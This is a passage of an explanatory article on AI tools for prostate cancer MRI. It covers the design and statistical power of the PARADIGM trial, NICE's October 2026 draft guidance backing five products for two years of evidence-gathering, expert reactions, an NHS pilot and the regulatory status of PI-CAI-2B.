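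The software's mistakes can also affect more patients than a radiologist's. If it overlooks a certain kind of tumour, it will do so in every hospital that uses the same version, whereas a radiologist who overlooks it affects the patients of one department, and colleagues may notice. If men with low scores go home without a biopsy or a second reading, years may pass before the missed cancers show up.

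### PARADIGM and what it can prove

High accuracy on old scans doesn't show what happens when doctors act on the results. PARADIGM, an international trial led from University College London, will come closer to showing this. The news site MedImaging International reported its launch in June 2026. The trial will enrol 500 men over 18 months at several hospitals.

A radiologist and an AI system will each read every man's scan, and the radiologist will not see the AI's output at first. Doctors will then biopsy any lesion that either marks. The main outcome is the detection of cancers of grade group 2 or higher. Because both read the same men's scans, differences between patients cannot bias the comparison.

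Suppose 30 percent of the men have significant cancer, as Saha's team assumed for PRIME. The trial would then have about 150 such cancers. If the AI alone found ten of them and the radiologist alone found another ten, the difference between their detection rates would be zero, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √20 / 150 ≈ 0.06,

or 6 percentage points. PARADIGM should therefore reveal a large gap, but it may not settle whether the AI is slightly worse.

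Veeru Kasivisvanathan, the chief investigator, says in the MedImaging International article that the study is "not about replacing radiologists". Its main comparison, however, is between the AI's independent reading and the radiologist's, and a hospital would need that evidence before letting software read scans alone. The results can also show how many cancers the AI and the radiologist find together, but not how a radiologist would behave after months of working with the system's advice.

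The announcement doesn't name the AI system or give a date for the results. Kasivisvanathan's group also ran PRIME, and he co-authored Twilt's reading study, so one of the PI-CAI systems is a plausible candidate. If enrolment began in mid-2026, it would finish around the end of 2027, so results seem unlikely before 2028.

The most convincing evidence for advice and sorting would come from a randomized trial. Researchers would randomly assign men, or whole hospitals, to scan readings with or without the AI, then count the significant cancers, grade group 1 cancers and biopsies in each group. They would also follow the men who went home without a biopsy, since a bad system could harm them without anyone noticing. The trial should also measure waiting times and radiologists' hours. Twilt and colleagues did not measure whether the AI made reading faster, although saving time is one of the main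 reasons to buy it.

### NICE's draft guidance

England may start using such products widely before this evidence exists. NICE published draft guidance on AI for prostate MRI on 23 October 2026, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*. NICE had scheduled the draft for August and the final version for 12 November, but the guidance was still a draft in early December.

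pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* reports that NHS hospitals could use five products for two years while they collect evidence. For another two, NICE wants more research first. The table adds the regulatory status that NICE listed in March 2026. A CE mark allows a company to sell a medical device in the European Union, and a UKCA mark is the British equivalent. Classes IIa and IIb are the two middle levels of risk.

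| Product | Company | Regulatory status in March 2026 | Draft advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR | Siemens Healthineers | CE, class IIb | Use for two years |
| DeepHealth Prostate | DeepHealth | CE, class IIb, for one part; another part awaiting approval | Use for two years |
| ProstatID | Bot Image | UKCA, class IIb | Use for two years |
| Prostate Intelligence (Pi) | Lucida Medical | CE, class IIb | Use for two years |
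| QP-Prostate | Quibim | UKCA, class IIa; CE, class IIb | Use for two years |
| hProstate | hevi AI | CE, class IIa | More research |
| mdprostate | mediaire | CE, class IIb | More research |

National Health Executive's *NICE backs AI prostate cancer detection tools for NHS use* confirms that the proposed use of the five products would take place during the two-year period. Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) wrongly gives the impression that the products have already completed it.

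The companies and hospitals will have to fill large gaps in the evidence during those two years. pharmaphorum lists accuracy in everyday practice, the number of biopsies, waiting times for biopsy and diagnosis, radiologists' capacity and workflow, and patient outcomes. NICE's early-use assessments are for products like these, which look promising but lack such evidence, and a recommendation expires unless a later review supports routine use.

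The draft covers only advice for radiologists examining men with suspected cancer. NICE excluded screening and active surveillance from the assessment, and a qualified radiologist must make the final decision on every scan. Adrian Hayter, NICE's chief medical officer, told Healthcare Today that the tools would "support, not replace, radiologists".

Reactions to the draft differed in tone. Amy Rylance of the charity Prostate Cancer UK said that AI could be a "game changer" and that men could get a faster and more accurate diagnosis. Prabhakar Rajan, a professor of urology at Queen Mary University of London, was more reserved. He told the Science Media Centre that good performance in spotting abnormalities is different from evidence that patients do better, and that such evidence "remains limited". He also wants to know whether the tools work equally well in different groups of patients. (Rajan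 declared consultancy or speaking fees from several medical companies, none of them among the makers of the seven products.)

Rajan's view fits the published studies better. Pi, one of the five products, had a lower AUC than the original radiologists in its British validation study. It may still help less experienced readers, and NICE's committee saw the most potential in hospitals without specialist expertise, but nobody can yet promise patients a more accurate diagnosis.

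A pilot funded by NHS England may provide some of the missing evidence. Digital Health's *NHS AI trial to diagnose prostate cancer up to a month faster* (2025) reports that up to 15 hospitals will use Pi to interpret scans, and that Leeds planned to test a one-day diagnostic service in 2026. If men there get their results sooner, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the software, because reserving same-day appointments for scans and biopsies would save weeks even if a radiologist read every scan.

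### The regulatory status of PI-CAI-2B

PI-CAI-2B is not among the seven products that NICE assessed, and there is no sign that any regulator has cleared it. The coverage of SCARLET-1 mentions no CE or UKCA mark and no clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. Hospitals can study the system but cannot buy it as an approved medical device.

To change that, a company would have to take responsibility for the software, freeze the version it wants to sell and provide evidence for a stated use. Guerbet, whose algorithm the system is based on, would be the obvious candidate. The companies whose intended use NICE lists all describe their products as support for clinicians. Approval of PI-CAI-2B for that use would not allow a hospital to let it clear patients by itself.
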